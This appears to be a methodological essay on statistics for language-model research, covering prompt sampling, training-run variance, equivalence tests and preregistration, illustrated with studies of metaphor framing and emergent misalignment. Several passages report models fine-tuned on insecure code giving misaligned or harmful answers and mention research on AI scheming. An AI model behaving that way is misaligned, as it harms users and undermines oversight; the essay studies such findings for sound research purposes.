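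Psychologists have warned since the 1970s of a similar mistake, the fixed-effect fallacy, which is treating the particular items in an experiment as if they were the only ones of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to prompts tested with a single sample, where random variation can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* concludes that replications should use new texts as well as new people. By that standard, repeating the Addison experiment exactly would show only that the Addison report produces the effect again.

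More samples help, but only up to a point. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a similar formula for test scores, in which extra samples reduce only the variation within each prompt. In the 50-text design, raising the samples from 20 to 100 would cut the standard error from 2.6 points to 1.7, but no number of samples could bring it below 1.4. A researcher with 50 texts would need about 2,600 samples of each version of each text to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point shift, while a researcher with 100 texts would need only 50.

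Every text should also appear in both versions. If the researcher used 50 cities for "beast" and 50 others for "problem", differences between the cities would add to the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much such pairing can help when comparing two models. On a test of 164 programming problems, the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to eight points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between two and four.

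### Questions, graders and models

The formula for texts leaves out other choices that can shift the result. If all 50 reports end with the same question, its wording may strengthen or weaken the metaphor's effect in all of them. Suppose the effect varies between wordings of the question with a standard deviation of three points. Using a single wording then raises the standard error from 2.6 points to 4.0, and adding texts does not reduce the part due to wording. Using five wordings lowers the standard error to 3.0.

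*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a general version of the formula, with separate terms for test items, prompt wordings, grading models and their combinations. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those from the full formula. The usual calculation omits errors that don't shrink as the number of items grows, so adding items can make a wrong result look more certain.

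The largest source of error depends on the task. In Messing's safety test, the choice of grading model accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings halved the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of error before spending the budget. These figures are for average safety ratings. The effect of a metaphor could have different sources of error, so a framing study would need its own pilot.

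A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models too. *GYROval* states that common methods for grouped data need about 50 groups (here, models) to work well. With 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Most framing studies have tested ten models or fewer, and many of those models share a developer. It is usually safer to report each model separately and claim nothing about untested models.

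A study should also show that its test measures values, a requirement researchers call construct validity. Error bars can't show this, however narrow they are. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, offers a checklist for construct validity and warns that a weak link between a task and the quality it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported claims.

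### Training runs as the unit

Each training run involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a study of training data has to count runs. If misalignment rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the questions are numerous enough to add little error, the standard error of the gap between two kinds of data is:

SE = σ √(1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of runs on each kind of data. Suppose σ is five points and a researcher finds a gap of 12 points. With one run on each kind of data, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, even if each model answers a million questions. With five runs on each, the standard error is 3.2 points and the gap is 3.8 standard errors. The usual threshold of 1.96 rises to about 2.3 here because ten runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

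If the standard deviation between runs were five points, four runs on each kind of data would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, but the same chance of detecting a five-point gap would take 17 runs on each. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments three times and reports the mean, which is better than a single run. But with the same standard deviation, three runs on each kind of data could establish only a gap of more than 11 points.

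Nobody can estimate σ, the run-to-run standard deviation, from a single pair of runs. The 18-point gap that Hu and colleagues found after masking metaphors would be convincing if σ were three points, but not if it were ten.

Results can vary widely between runs of the same training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three models trained for 180 steps on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.75%, 2.75% and 4.25% of the time. Three trained on an educational version did so 4.5%, 6.25% and 7.25% of the time. A researcher with one run of each could have found almost no gap or one of 5.5 points. The average gap is 3.1 points (p ≈ 0.05, with each run as one data point). The gap runs in the opposite direction from the original result in GPT-4o, where the educational version was the harmless one, so a training result also needs testing in more than one model.

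Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, collected more than a million responses in the largest such study to date. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). In two models, training on insecure code caused significantly more misalignment with both seeds. In three others, it did so with only one seed, the same one each time. A study that used only one seed would therefore have found either two susceptible models or five, depending on the seed. For the reason Gelman gave, a result that is significant with only one seed doesn't prove that the seeds differ, but it does show that a single run can't settle much.

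Researchers also need to choose their test questions before they see the model's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study of emergent misalignment found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had selected for interesting answers, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

The control data matter as much as the number of runs. Each run should use a different set of rewordings, so that the result doesn't depend on a single set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also counts harmful behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it doesn't come from a loss of ability. A model that gives dangerous medical advice because it can no longer follow the question has become less competent, but its values may not have changed.

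### How to show that a frame does nothing

A study can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, such as three points in either direction, then tests whether the data rule out an effect of three points or more in the predicted direction, and does the same for the opposite direction. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

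Combined with an ordinary significance test, the method has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a margin of three points.

| Observed shift | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.65 | 3.6 to 12.4 | 2.8 to 13.2 | There is an effect |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any effect is too small to matter |
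| 2.0 | 2.65 | −2.4 to 6.4 | −3.2 to 7.2 | Undecided |

The 50-text design could not show that a metaphor's effect is below three points, because even an observed shift of zero would have a 90% interval extending more than four points on each side. A design with 200 texts and 50 samples of each version would have a standard error of one point, and about an 82% chance of ruling out a three-point effect if the true effect were zero.

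The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of trained models on how well they predicted text. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 on the paper's measure of error, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either figure.

Researchers can justify a margin in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five points because gaps of 30 to 48 points separated the groups of models it compared, and it also reported results for margins of three and seven. A replication can set its margin at an effect too small for the original study to have found reliably. In an example from Lakens, a study with 21 people in each group reported that seeing organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. A larger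 replication found almost no difference and ruled out any effect that the original would have had more than a one-in-three chance of detecting. For a metaphor in a prompt, a natural margin is the average shift that ordinary paraphrases produce, or the smallest shift that would matter to someone relying on the model's advice.

AI researchers rarely state a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to take up less memory performs as well as the original, and found that none had a margin declared in advance. Chun and Elkins are an exception among the framing studies, with a margin of three points.

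Singh also provides a formula for the number of test items, but its answer appears too low. For one comparison of two compressed models, it gives 2,730 items for an 80% chance of showing that they are within two points of each other. The formula allows for the failure of only one of the two tests, so the real chance would be about 60%. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780 items. With either formula, halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

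In that comparison, the two models' scores on 1,000 mathematics problems differed by only 0.6 points, but 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly by only the first model and 8.5% by only the second. Because opposite changes can cancel out in the average, a study claiming that a frame has no effect should report both the average shift and how many answers changed, compared with the number that change under a paraphrase.

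### Writing the plan first

Researchers choose the texts, questions, models, graders and margin, and they can make each choice to get the result they want. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested how much such choices affect an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for excluding answers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above one. Some of that spread must be chance or real differences between models, and Vaccaro doesn't claim to settle whether models show anchoring. But someone who ran all the versions could report only a few of them and show a consistent effect, no effect or a reversed one.

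Preregistration limits this freedom. In the crime example, the plan would include the exact model version and the full wording of every text and question. It would also specify the number of samples, the margin, any condition to test, how to treat refusals and how to grade free answers. In Vaccaro's template, researchers also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and they must report results for every version in the plan. They can still explore other versions if they label those results as exploratory.

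Plans also need a rule for what happens when researchers depart from them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, registered the rule that any recorded deviation would make its claims "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the paper applied the rule.

Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment on a language model when it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes selective reporting worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but preregistration can't fully prevent it, because a determined researcher can run the experiment privately and then register the version that worked.

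In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to limit p-hacking. The researcher registers the experiment and a rule for choosing a model, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so the prompt can't have been tuned to that model. They tested the idea on two questions where there was no true effect. Prompts and settings that produced a false effect in one model failed to do so in the next 73.9% of the time on one question and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, six of seven false effects disappeared.

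The 72.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. For that question, models had to choose which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and an effect counted if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 cases. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would disappear by chance alone. The first question doesn't have this weakness, because models had to find AI-written reviews among reviews from 2020, and the correct number was zero.

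If an effect of the word "beast" found in one model doesn't appear in a second, the original result may have been wrong, or the two models may differ. When the claim is about a particular model already in use, a better check is to register the analysis and then test that model on new texts written by someone else.

### When the risk is urgent

One objection is that this standard takes too long to meet. If wording in training data can make a model dangerous, developers may need to know before anyone has finished 17 training runs. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute faced a similar concern about AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They ask for hypotheses, control conditions and fewer strong claims from anecdotes because they take the risk seriously.

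They compare this with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn sign language. Those researchers relied on striking examples, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. After he published, funding for the whole field collapsed. Weak evidence can therefore also harm researchers whose question was worth asking.

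But the objection is partly right, because it can make sense to act on a claim before it is proven. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that metaphors in its training data spread harmful behaviour. If an extra audit costs $20,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage should the claim be true, the audit is worth paying for, because its expected saving is $100,000. The developer can order it and still believe that the claim is probably false. A preliminary result can likewise justify a delay or a larger study.

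Expensive precautions need better evidence, partly because they can backfire. After reading Hu and colleagues' paper, a developer might remove metaphors from all its training data. But in the same paper, masking metaphors in good medical advice made the advice less effective at repairing a misaligned model. If the paper's results are right, removing metaphors everywhere could do harm as well as good.

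Treating a preliminary result as established also causes problems for later researchers who build on it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Hu and colleagues for the statement that metaphorical language in training data can "suffice to activate broad misalignment". Hu and colleagues' main experiments combined the metaphors with harmful advice, so they don't show that metaphor alone is sufficient.

Prompt studies can also meet this standard with few resources. Fifty reports in four versions (beast, virus, problem and a paraphrase of problem), with 20 samples of each, come to 4,000 short answers. Most of the work is in writing the reports. Training studies need more computing, since four runs take about four times as much as one, but a developer can start with small models and use larger ones only to test effects that hold up in the small ones.

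Some claims need much less evidence. If a developer says that no wording will make its model give instructions for a poison, one repeatable counterexample refutes the claim without any control group. The counterexample doesn't show how often the model would do this for ordinary users, or that a metaphor in the prompt caused the response.
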